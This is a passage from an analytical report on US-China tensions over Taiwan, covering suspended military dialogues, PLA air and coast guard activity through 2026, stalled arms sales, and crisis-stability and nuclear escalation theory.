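2. Cancelled: the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defence officials.
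3. Cancelled: meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers discuss how their ships and aircraft behave near each other.
4. Suspended: cooperation on returning illegal immigrants.
5. Suspended: legal assistance in criminal matters.
6. Suspended: cooperation against transnational crime.
7. Suspended: cooperation against narcotics.
8. Suspended: talks on climate change.

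The talks Beijing cancelled were all military, and such talks exist to prevent the kind of accident that worried American officials that week. Of the talks it suspended, those on climate and narcotics hurt Washington most, because President Joe Biden wanted a climate agenda and Chinese help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, written for Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Shattuck (2026) argues that Beijing expected the closures to harm the United States more than China.

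Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels when they met in November 2023, fifteen months after the visit. General C.Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart that December. The policy talks resumed in January 2024, and another round followed in September. The theatre commanders were the last to speak, in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, held a call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. Wu's command covers the South China Sea. The Eastern Theater Command, which would run most operations against Taiwan, did not take part in the call.

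According to Shattuck, the military talks, including the maritime meetings, have continued under President Donald Trump. Some civilian cooperation has also returned. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that by November 2026 Xi was citing joint work on narcotics and on the return of illegal immigrants as successes.

### Linkage, and the case for taking Taiwan out of it

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger made it a principle of American policy towards the Soviet Union. They did not want Moscow to enjoy cooperation in one area while exploiting tension elsewhere, and Nixon threatened to cancel a summit to make the Soviets limit their support for North Vietnam. The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson disagreed, comparing each negotiation to a separate turn of the roulette wheel, with "no necessary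 connection between the throws".

Shattuck's examples of the opposite practice, delinking, had mixed results. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev separated the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles from a wider arms control package, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude it. In 1994 Bill Clinton gave up leverage over China when he stopped making its trade status depend on human rights, although Beijing had made no progress on them.

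Shattuck wants Beijing to follow Gorbachev's example, so that neither government closes the channels that lower the risk of war over Taiwan, even though they still disagree about it. Military talks are most useful when relations are bad, but that is when linkage shuts them down, and reopening them can take years. The current talks on AI could be cut off next. Shattuck adds that China's punishments often fail. After Lithuania and Taiwan agreed in 2021 to exchange unofficial offices, China boycotted Lithuanian goods and closed its embassy in Vilnius. Lithuania found other markets, and in June 2026 Lithuania and China restored relations at the level of chargé d'affaires, a rank below ambassador. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Four Years Later* (2026) found no apparent Lithuanian concession on Taiwan in return, though it did not rule out a later one.

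Chinese officials, however, call Taiwan "the very core of China's core interests" and regard the American promises in the three communiqués as the basis of diplomatic relations. In their view, Taiwan cannot be treated as one dispute among many, and carrying on as normal after a breach of those promises would suggest that China could accept it. Shattuck concedes that Chinese leaders may also fear looking weak.

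If, as Shattuck's account suggests, Beijing closed these channels because Washington valued them more than Beijing did, then promising never to close them again would mean giving up leverage for nothing. Shattuck does not clearly say what Beijing might accept in return, and suggests that it might take pressure from other countries, or a scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, to change Beijing's mind. Washington could also use leverage of its own, for instance by making a trade deal depend on Chinese restraint around Taiwan, which would link the issues more closely.

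### The median line stops working

Taiwan's defence ministry began publishing reports of Chinese flights in 2020, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), so earlier years have no comparable public record. That year's flights followed visits by two American officials, Health Secretary Alex Azar in August and Under Secretary of State Keith Krach in September. During Krach's visit and the exercise around it, 22 PLA aircraft crossed the median line in two days. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then denied that the line existed.

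For almost two years after that denial, the PLA still respected the line. The Diplomat's *Since the Pelosi Visit, China Has Created a New Normal* (2023) counts no crossings between Krach's visit and Pelosi's, evidently leaving out one by an attack helicopter in May 2022 that the Global Taiwan Institute includes. Domino Theory's *What Median Line* counts three days on which Chinese aircraft crossed between 9 September 2020 and 2 August 2022, and 321 between 3 August 2022 and 8 August 2024.

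The yearly totals kept rising. The Global Taiwan Institute counts 565 crossings in 2022 (302 of them in August), 703 in 2023, 1,472 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2025. Before the visit, routine flights were mostly by patrol and electronic warfare aircraft in the southwestern part of Taiwan's air defence identification zone. Afterwards they included more fighters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Recent ADIZ Violations*.

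### Exercises with names

In August 2022 the PLA announced "joint operations" without giving them a name. Since then it has named its large exercises around Taiwan, and each has followed a political event that Beijing objected to.

| Date | Exercise | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | No name | Pelosi's visit |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai Ing-wen met Speaker Kevin McCarthy in California |
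| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | President Lai Ching-te's inauguration |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai called China a hostile force and tightened security rules |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms package |

In April 2023, Tsai and McCarthy met in California instead of Taipei, but China still responded with significant diplomatic and military measures, according to CSIS's *Analyzing China's Escalation after Taiwan President Tsai Ing-wen's 2023 U.S. Transit*.

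The PLA began Justice Mission 2025, a live-fire exercise around Taiwan, on 29 December 2025. It said it would practise blockading key ports, and its spokesman called the exercise a "stern warning" to separatists and to outside interference, according to The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025). The PLA first announced five zones around the island, and Taiwan's defence ministry later reported an eighth. The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025) reported that China's coast guard had announced a cordon across both ends of the Strait and around the east of Taiwan. Trump said the drills did not concern him, because China conducts naval exercises near Taiwan "all the time".

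In its 2026 report on the Chinese threat, which Reuters reviewed, Taiwan's defence ministry found that China's recent exercises had all centred on controlling the island's sea lanes, and that China still lacked the capability for an amphibious assault (The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026)).

### 2026: fewer aircraft, more coast guard ships

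After three years of growth, the number of Chinese flights fell by about half. In *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, Connell (2026) compiles the defence ministry's daily figures for the Taiwan Security Monitor. They show 294 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) around the island in November 2026, compared with 402 in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024. November was still the busiest month of 2026.

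The table covers months for which the project published a direct comparison. The earlier figures come from Connell and Walberg (2026), *Strait Snapshot, February 2026 Update*, and their May and June editions, and from Connell (2026), *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 492 | 190 | −61% |
| May | 458 | 274 | −40% |
| June | 499 | 208 | −58% |
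| September | 444 | 255 | −43% |
| October | 318 | 232 | −27% |
| November | 402 | 294 | −27% |

Sorties in the other months of 2026 numbered 270 in January, 173 in March, 229 in April, 260 in July and 173 in August. Every month from January to November had fewer sorties than the same month of 2025, though the gap has narrowed since the summer.

The PLA flew less often but to the same places, and a change in the size of the flights does not explain the fall in sorties. In an analysis for the Asia Society, Ho and Morris (2026) compared the period from 1 January to 19 August in both years. Sorties dropped from 3,603 to 1,763. Days with no aircraft rose from 12 to 43, and days with more than 50 aircraft fell from eight to none. The share of aircraft that crossed the median line or entered the identification zone was 71.3 percent in both years.

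The lower level is still high by 2021 standards. According to Ho and Morris, about 5.4 aircraft a day crossed the line or entered the zone in that part of 2026, compared with 11 a day in 2025. In 2021, when crossings were almost unknown, the average was under three. In November 2026 alone, PLA aircraft crossed the median line 137 times, about six times the total for the whole period from September 2020 to the Pelosi visit.

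Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows why flights declined. Diplomacy explains some of the timing. The PLA flew 82 sorties from 15 to 18 September 2026, in the week before Beijing announced Xi's visit to Washington, but only 15 in the five days during and just after the visit. It averaged four a day during the November summit week in Shenzhen and flew none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. Connell thinks the September pattern fits an air force that applies pressure before high-level meetings and stands down during them, but adds that timing is the only evidence of intent. Summits cannot explain the whole decline, since Ho and Morris find it already emerging in the last quarter of 2025. The defence ministry's threat report cites an "unprecedented" purge of senior officers as a reason Beijing's decisions have become harder to predict, but does not offer it as a reason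 for fewer flights.

At sea, by contrast, navy ship numbers barely changed, and detections of other Chinese government ships rose from 183 to 457 over the same part of the year. Records from Taiwan's coast guard show that most of these ships belonged to the China Coast Guard. The additional ships make up for only about 15 percent of the missing sorties, so Ho and Morris do not conclude that China moved the same amount of pressure from air to sea. They emphasise where the ships went.

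Until 2026 China's coast guard had concentrated on Taiwan's outlying islands. In early 2024, after an accident between a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and Chinese fishermen near Kinmen, Beijing rejected the "restricted waters" that Taiwan maintains around the island, and its ships have been entering them since. On 1 June 2026, after Japan and the Philippines announced that they would negotiate a maritime boundary east of Taiwan's main island, Beijing sent a coast guard formation to the area, where ships would arrive with supplies or reinforcements in a war. From 6 to 9 June Chinese ships hailed foreign merchant vessels there. On 4 July a second formation relieved the first, and Beijing began calling the operation "normalized law-enforcement patrols".

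By the end of November, the Taiwan Security Monitor had counted 72 Chinese coast guard incursions for the year, six of them in November. Some were entries into restricted waters off Kinmen, which challenge Taiwan's control of a boundary it enforces. Others were patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone, including two in November. These patrols do not cross a territorial limit, but by calling them law enforcement, Beijing claims a right to police those waters.

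In early November 2026, more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard ships operated around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and in the western Pacific. China did not announce or name the operation. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that it was larger than the Justice Mission 2025 exercise and included simulated attacks on cities, and that a Chinese submarine had launched a long-range ballistic missile into the Chinese mainland. The official called it "silent intimidation" and compared China to a robber who hides a gun in a coat pocket so that the teller hands over the money but nobody raises the alarm (Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026)).

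Defence Minister Wellington Koo called the operations "area denial" drills, meaning practice at stopping outside forces from aiding Taiwan. China's defence ministry had said in October that the aircraft carrier Liaoning trains in the western Pacific every year and that the training targets no country, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says China is conducting 'area denial' drills in Western Pacific*.

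Most of the numbers come from Taiwanese officials, who want foreign attention, but other evidence supports the scale. Two American think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, concluded from satellite images of a naval base that the deployment involved two of China's three carriers and at least four of its ten missile cruisers, according to World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026). They noted that ships from three theatre commands took part, whereas earlier exercises had relied mainly on the Eastern command. They suggest that Beijing did not announce the deployment so that others on this scale would come to look normal and give less warning of a real blockade. China also did not announce a deployment in December 2024 that Taiwan's defence ministry described as the largest since 1996, according to a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, *Пекін розгорнув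 поблизу Тайваню найбільший за останні 30 років військово-морський флот*.

### How much of this the visit caused

China was already putting military pressure on Taiwan before Pelosi's visit. Lewis (2023), in *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, counted 972 aircraft in Taiwan's air defense identification zone in 2021 and 1,737 in 2022. On one day in January 2022, after a member of the US House had proposed a bill to arm Taiwan, the PLA sent 39 aircraft, nearly as many as the 49 it sent on 5 August. Beijing was already tying its flights to political events, and if the trend had simply continued, the number of aircraft would have risen in 2022 even without Pelosi's visit.

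Chinese military flights near Taiwan had been increasing for two years before August 2022, but they rarely crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. Within weeks of the visit, crossings rose from a handful to several hundred. Analysts still disagree about whether the visit provoked this change or gave Beijing an occasion for something it already meant to do.

The Global Taiwan Institute holds that the visit was a pretext. Beijing had denied the line's existence in 2020 and again in July 2022, before Pelosi landed. Without her visit, the institute argues, China would have acted on another event, such as Tsai's meeting with McCarthy or Lai's inauguration. Later events give this some support. After an accident at Kinmen in 2024, Beijing rejected a boundary, much as it had after Pelosi's visit. In 2026 it sent its coast guard east of Taiwan after an announcement by Japan and the Philippines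 in which Taiwan had no part.

Beijing's efforts to prevent the visit count against the strong version of the argument, and so does the record of the previous two years. Between September 2020 and July 2022, Washington and Taipei gave Beijing many occasions to act, including visits, agreements and speeches, and the PLA responded with flights that stayed behind the line. The institute replies that Beijing was waiting for a sufficiently high-profile event. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because the only sign that an event was big enough is that Beijing acted on it.

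The visit probably determined when and how abruptly the median line collapsed, while Beijing's longer-term plans determined the direction of change. The visit had even less effect on later activity. Crossings doubled in 2024, after voters had elected Lai, and flights halved in 2026 even though no one had reversed anything Pelosi did. Chinese officials reject this framing and describe the exercises as a legitimate defence of sovereignty against separatists and foreign interference. In October 2026 the defence ministry called the PLA's routine training around the island "natural and justified".

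### Arms sales and the war with Iran

The $11.1 billion package of December 2025 included 82 HIMARS rocket launchers, self-propelled howitzers and Javelin anti-tank missiles. Beijing imposed sanctions on 20 American arms manufacturers and held the Justice Mission 2025 exercise less than two weeks after the announcement.

The next package, worth about $14 billion, is for air defence. According to Mint's *Taiwan's US arms pipeline is slowing*, it includes hundreds of Patriot interceptors, nine NASAMS batteries (which shoot down aircraft, drones and cruise missiles) and a command system to connect them. Congress cleared it informally in January 2026, but the White House has not sent Congress the formal notification required before the sale can go ahead.

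The administration has given two reasons for pausing arms sales to Taiwan. In May the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told Congress that the sales were on pause so that American forces would have the munitions they needed for Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran (Reason's *Why Has Trump Stopped Selling Weapons to Taiwan?* (2026)). Trump gave the other reason the same month, when he said of holding the package back that "it depends on China" (Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)).

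The United States is short of interceptors. Reason reports that it used up its air defence stocks rapidly in the war, firing more interceptors to protect Israel than the Israeli military did. The stalled package consists largely of such missiles. The administration maintains that American stocks remain adequate, which weakens the case for the delay. Approval also only starts a process that takes years, so notifying Congress now would not take any interceptors from the Gulf this year. Taiwan was already waiting for $29.72 billion of weapons it had bought. The first two of the 66 new F-16 fighters it ordered in 2019 had only reached Hawaii by late September 2026.

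The war also affects Taiwan's defence because interceptors fired at Iranian missiles are no longer available to American forces in the Pacific. Taiwan's threat report concludes that China is studying the American weaknesses that the war exposed, including rapid ammunition use, strained air defences and uncertain allied cooperation.

In *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (German Marshall Fund, November 2026), Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk count the delay as the fourth major interruption in arms sales to Taiwan in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15. They note that worry about relations with Beijing often lay behind the earlier pauses. They argue that China now sees proof that it has a say in when the United States sells arms. They also expect Beijing to be angrier when the hold ends the longer it lasts, so they recommend moving quickly and starting with a small part of the package.

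Trump's remark made Taiwan's weapons depend on Chinese conduct elsewhere, much as China had made talks depend on American conduct towards Taiwan. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, argues that such bargaining can strengthen deterrence if it speeds up arms deliveries and makes Taiwan's economy more valuable to Washington. It also shows Beijing that American commitments are negotiable, which invites it to probe for the point at which Washington would trade them away. Messingschlager wrote in February, when faster deliveries were still plausible. The hold has removed that benefit, but the risk remains. The evidence of such probing is mixed. Chinese flights fell during the hold, but the coast guard moved east of Taiwan and the navy staged its large November deployment.

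### Taiwan at the Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Xi raised Taiwan each time. In Beijing in May, Xi called it "the most important issue" between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy was unchanged and that taking the island by force would be "a terrible mistake". Trump was less clear, saying he was not looking for anyone "to go independent" and wanted both Taiwan and China to cool down.

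At the White House in September, Xi tried to turn those comments into policy by urging Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", which implied that Trump already held that position. Glaser and Munk report that Trump did not adopt it. A few days later Koo said that American arms sales policy had not changed, while the $14 billion package stayed on hold, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

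In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations (The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026)). According to Chinese state media, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is the established American wording. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that the statement was an important part of the talks. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call constructive strategic stability, and Xi proposed closer contact on AI safety.

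None of the three meetings settled the arms package. Congress has begun pressing the issue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill that would cut the congressional review period for sales to Taiwan to 15 days, and on 1 December 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed the delayed package among the matters for the new Congress to examine, according to UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*. Asked on 4 December when he would decide, Trump answered only that "we will make a decision". Xi is due in Florida in mid-December for a G20 summit hosted by Trump, according to UDN's *對台140億美元軍售案 川普：將作出決定*.

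## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, observes that the phrase has as much to do with politics and economics as with the balance of weapons. Military analysts use the narrower term "crisis stability" for a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Crisis stability matters for Taiwan because Chinese and American forces both rely on ships, airfields and satellites that an enemy could badly damage in the opening hours of a war.

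### Deterrence, peace and arms races

A government deters an attack by convincing an opponent that attacking would turn out worse than leaving things as they are. Deterrence can still fail in a crisis, because an opponent that would much prefer peace may attack if it believes that war is about to start and that whoever strikes first will lose less. A crisis is more stable when this incentive to strike first is weaker.

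The incentive to strike first in a crisis depends on how exposed each side's forces are, so it can be strong between countries that have been at peace for years and absent between countries that quarrel constantly.

Arms-race stability, in which neither side keeps adding weapons because the other does, can conflict with crisis stability. In *The strategy of conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this with a limit on missile numbers. Suppose a country needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker needs 20 missiles to cut a force of 20 to ten, but 240 to cut a force of 80 to ten. Either side could therefore disarm the other under a treaty that allows each 20 missiles, but not under one that allows each 80. The lower limit slows the arms race but makes a surprise attack easier.

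### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling first treated the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), published by RAND, a US defence research organisation. He asked whether two rational players could be driven towards attack because each fears what the other fears.

A simple model illustrates the incentive to strike first. Suppose peace is worth 0 to a government, which loses F in a war it starts and S if the enemy strikes first. S is normally larger than F, because the enemy's opening attack destroys ships and aircraft that could have fought back. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike.

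- If it attacks, it loses F for certain.
- If it waits, it loses S with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected loss is p × S.

Attacking is the smaller loss when p × S is greater than F, or in other words when p is greater than F/S. These illustrative losses show how the threshold moves:

| Loss in a war one starts (F) | Loss if struck first (S) | Threshold (F/S) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
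| 20 | 60 | one third |
| 20 | 25 | 0.8 |

A government that prefers peace would still attack once it put the chance of being struck above 20 percent if S is 100, or above 80 percent if S is 25.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, derived the general form of this threshold and called it the "critical risk". It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first.

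A government may also strike because it fears that the other is frightened enough to strike first. Suppose two governments have F at 20 and S at 60, and each sees a 10 percent chance that the other wants war for its own reasons. Both wait, because 10 percent is well below the one-third threshold. Then two aircraft collide, and one government starts to think there is a 30 percent chance that the other will strike out of fear. Its estimate of being attacked rises to 37 percent, which is the original 10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90. Striking first now looks better to it than waiting, although both governments still prefer peace. If S were 25, the same scare would leave both far below the threshold.

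Ellsberg's remedy was to protect the weapons a country would retaliate with, without making them much better at striking first. Submarines and mobile missiles meet both conditions. He contrasted them with a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe, which could have done great damage in an American first strike but would have been easy for the Soviet Union to destroy by firing first. They would have raised the Soviet S and lowered the American F, reducing both governments' thresholds.

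### What the model leaves out

Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He wrote it for all-out nuclear attack, but a war over Taiwan could begin with a seized islet or a sunken patrol boat. Nobody can measure F, S or p, and leaders may act on impulse or lose control of subordinates. The model includes only two choices, but a government could also move its forces, make an offer or telephone the other side.

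Peace may also be worth less than 0. Beijing might value it at −10, for example, if it came to think that peace meant slowly losing Taiwan. With F at 20 and S at 60, the threshold would then fall from one third to 0.2. At −20 the threshold would be 0, and attacking would be no worse than peace even if Beijing had no fear of being struck. Such a war would be preventive, meant to forestall a future decline such as falling behind in chips or advanced AI, rather than pre-emptive, meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent.

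A first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements that two governments would both prefer to war. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 10. Each will accept any settlement that gives it at least 40, so any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is acceptable to both. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 55 percent, each holds out for at least 45, and fewer splits are acceptable to both. At 65 percent, each wants at least 55, and no split satisfies both. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to rule out every deal, though smaller ones make other kinds of war more likely.

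### Targets worth hitting early

American forces near Taiwan depend on a few places. According to *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper (Stares and Sacks, 2025), fighters can fly over Taiwan without refuelling from only two US air bases, both on the Japanese island of Okinawa. The main US base on Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Japan also hosts the only American carrier group based abroad. A missile attack in the first hour of a war could catch aircraft parked close together and ships at their piers, but two days later many of them might be gone. Carriers at sea are harder to hit, but China is extending the range of its anti-ship missiles. According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon now judges that an anti-ship version of the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, is operational.

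Both sides have an incentive to attack the other's satellites early in a war. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, some of which help direct long-range missiles. American commanders would want to blind them early. The report also judges that the PLA "almost certainly" plans to attack American satellites in a war, and that its jammers and lasers could do so with little warning. Chinese cyber operations aim to disrupt an enemy's command networks early in a conflict.

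Armed forces can reduce these temptations by spreading aircraft over many airfields, building concrete shelters, burying fuel tanks and replacing a few large satellites with many small ones. China has begun launching large constellations of communication satellites, partly for this reason. Each measure lowers the owner's S and raises the attacker's F. AI could raise or lower F, S and p by finding hidden targets or by changing how officers read a warning.

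Dispersal is safer when armed forces have made it routine in peacetime than when they begin it during a crisis. Suppose the United States disperses its aircraft during a crisis, cutting its S from 60 to 25. Its threshold for striking first rises from one third to 0.8. But Beijing, seeing the aircraft move, might raise its estimate of the chance of an American attack from 20 to 40 percent, past its own threshold of one third. Stares and Sacks argue that the United States would have strong reasons to protect its forces at the first sign of danger, before any president had decided to fight, and that Chinese planners would almost surely see the precautions as a prelude to intervention. China might then strike American bases while Washington was still deciding.

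The PLA already keeps near Taiwan many of the missiles, air defences and fighters it would need for an attack, and its routine patrols make the signs of one harder to recognise. Stares and Sacks quote Admiral Samuel Paparo's warning that "the fig leaf of an exercise" could soon hide a real operation. An adversary that expects little warning has to estimate p from poor evidence, and may put it too high or too low.

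### Entanglement and three ways to escalate

A government can widen a war deliberately. Escalation can also be accidental, as when a missile strays or a pilot misunderstands an order. It is inadvertent when a government intends an act but does not foresee how the other side will interpret it.

Entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, sensors, missiles or command networks, makes inadvertent escalation more likely. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, that the DF-26 appears to have entirely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. American forces would want to destroy DF-26 launchers quickly to protect ships and bases, but they might not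 be able to tell which launchers were nuclear.

A conventional campaign could threaten China's nuclear forces in other ways. An American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines might mistakenly sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Strikes on radars and command posts might cut the links that Chinese leaders would use to order retaliation. Stares and Sacks warn that Beijing could interpret early attacks on command networks, missile bases, air defences and ballistic missile submarines as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent, which would put it under pressure to use nuclear weapons.

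American officers could make a similar mistake. The Pentagon describes one version of the DF-27 as a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. If China fired one at a distant base, American warning crews would have to judge in minutes whether its warhead was nuclear.

Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, Kristensen and colleagues report. Even a large nuclear power could not be sure of destroying all of those forces, because the new silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles and mobile launchers can hide in tunnels across large mountain areas. It is less certain that leaders in Beijing would feel confident of this in a war. Some Chinese researchers fear that AI could help the United States find China's missiles, though nobody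 has shown that it can, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

### China's arsenal and its no-first-use pledge

The Pentagon's latest estimate, from December 2025, put China's nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and on track to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Independent estimates are close to that figure. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* compares the three largest arsenals, using data from the Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases ready for use.

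| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | about 34 |

No treaty limits the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit. In July 2024 China also broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

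China may not reach 1,000 nuclear warheads as soon as the Pentagon expects. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, and it would need to add about 75 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos with missiles, but commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading.

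China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated the pledge and said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. The United States has never made such a promise. The Pentagon argues that China increasingly uses its arsenal to deter conventional intervention too, which blurs the pledge and raises the risk of unintended escalation. An earlier Pentagon report judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy, and think its threshold for nuclear use is probably high.

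Beijing's motives affect how worrying its nuclear buildup is. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China built its older force to retaliate against Soviet cities, and that this force was of little use against the United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to see the United States as their main adversary and feared that American strikes and missile defences would leave them unable to retaliate. On this account, China is expanding its arsenal to restore its deterrent. The expansion may even help in a crisis, since a government that trusts its forces to survive has less reason to use them early. But American planners cannot be sure of China's motives, and some interpret the same silos as preparation for nuclear coercion. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes the state of the nuclear relationship more to widening gaps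 in perception than to deliberate design.

### The debate on launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The Pentagon says China is moving towards this posture, which the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike". China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the warning. In December 2024 the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in such a counterstrike.

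According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, the American analysts David Logan and Phillip Saunders concluded in 2025 that China had assembled the sensors, ready forces and command chain the posture needs. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, and think the same equipment could simply help China disperse its missiles and fire quickly after an attack. They also note that the United States and Russia have long kept silo missiles and warning systems of this kind, and describe them as stabilising.

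In the model's terms, launch on warning reduces what an enemy gains by attacking silos, because the missiles may already have left. It also lowers China's own S, but it makes false alarms more dangerous. Schelling explains in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and that for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* argues that the change cuts Chinese decision time from hours to minutes. If Beijing launched on a false alarm, it would break its no-first-use pledge while believing it was keeping it.

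China still has few missile-warning satellites, with estimates ranging from three to five, and Defence24 argues that losing even one could leave the network blind. An enemy might therefore want to disable the network early, and the loss of a satellite during a fight over Taiwan could look to China like the start of a nuclear attack.

### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

History suggests that mutual fear seldom starts wars by itself. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in the past century, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Governments have many reasons not to strike first. Doing so gives up any chance that the crisis will pass, makes the attacker look like the aggressor, and may bring in countries that would have stayed out.

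Three cases of pre-emptive war are too few to show whether a Taiwan crisis would lead to one, and two of them are worrying precedents. In 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and aircraft on crowded airfields are still vulnerable to that kind of attack. In 1950 China attacked American-led forces as they advanced towards its border. Even so, the rarity of pre-emptive war is good reason to doubt that a Taiwan crisis would turn into war just because both sides had vulnerable bases. It is weaker evidence about a conflict in which shooting had already begun, because governments would have already lost most of the benefits of peace that usually restrain them.

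### Invasion and blockade

An invasion would give both sides strong reasons to strike early. China's landing ships would be most exposed while loading and crossing the Strait, so American and Taiwanese commanders would want to sink them before they arrived. Chinese commanders would know this, so before the fleet sailed they would be tempted to destroy the missiles, aircraft and bases that threatened it.

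A blockade works slowly, by stopping ships and waiting for Taiwan to give in. On the first day, neither navy would lose much by holding fire for another day, and diplomats would have time to work. Beijing could also start by adding inspections to the coast guard patrols it already calls law enforcement, leaving Washington to decide whether to shoot first.

Chinese thinking about timing offers some support for this argument. According to World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, the Asia Society's December 2026 report on China concludes that deterrence of a large attack on Taiwan still holds. One contributor, Lyle Morris, thinks Xi believes time is on Beijing's side, though Taiwan's 2028 election could change that judgement. Another, David Finkelstein, lists possible reasons China has not attacked, including a belief that its present pressure is working and doubts about the PLA's ability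 to fight.

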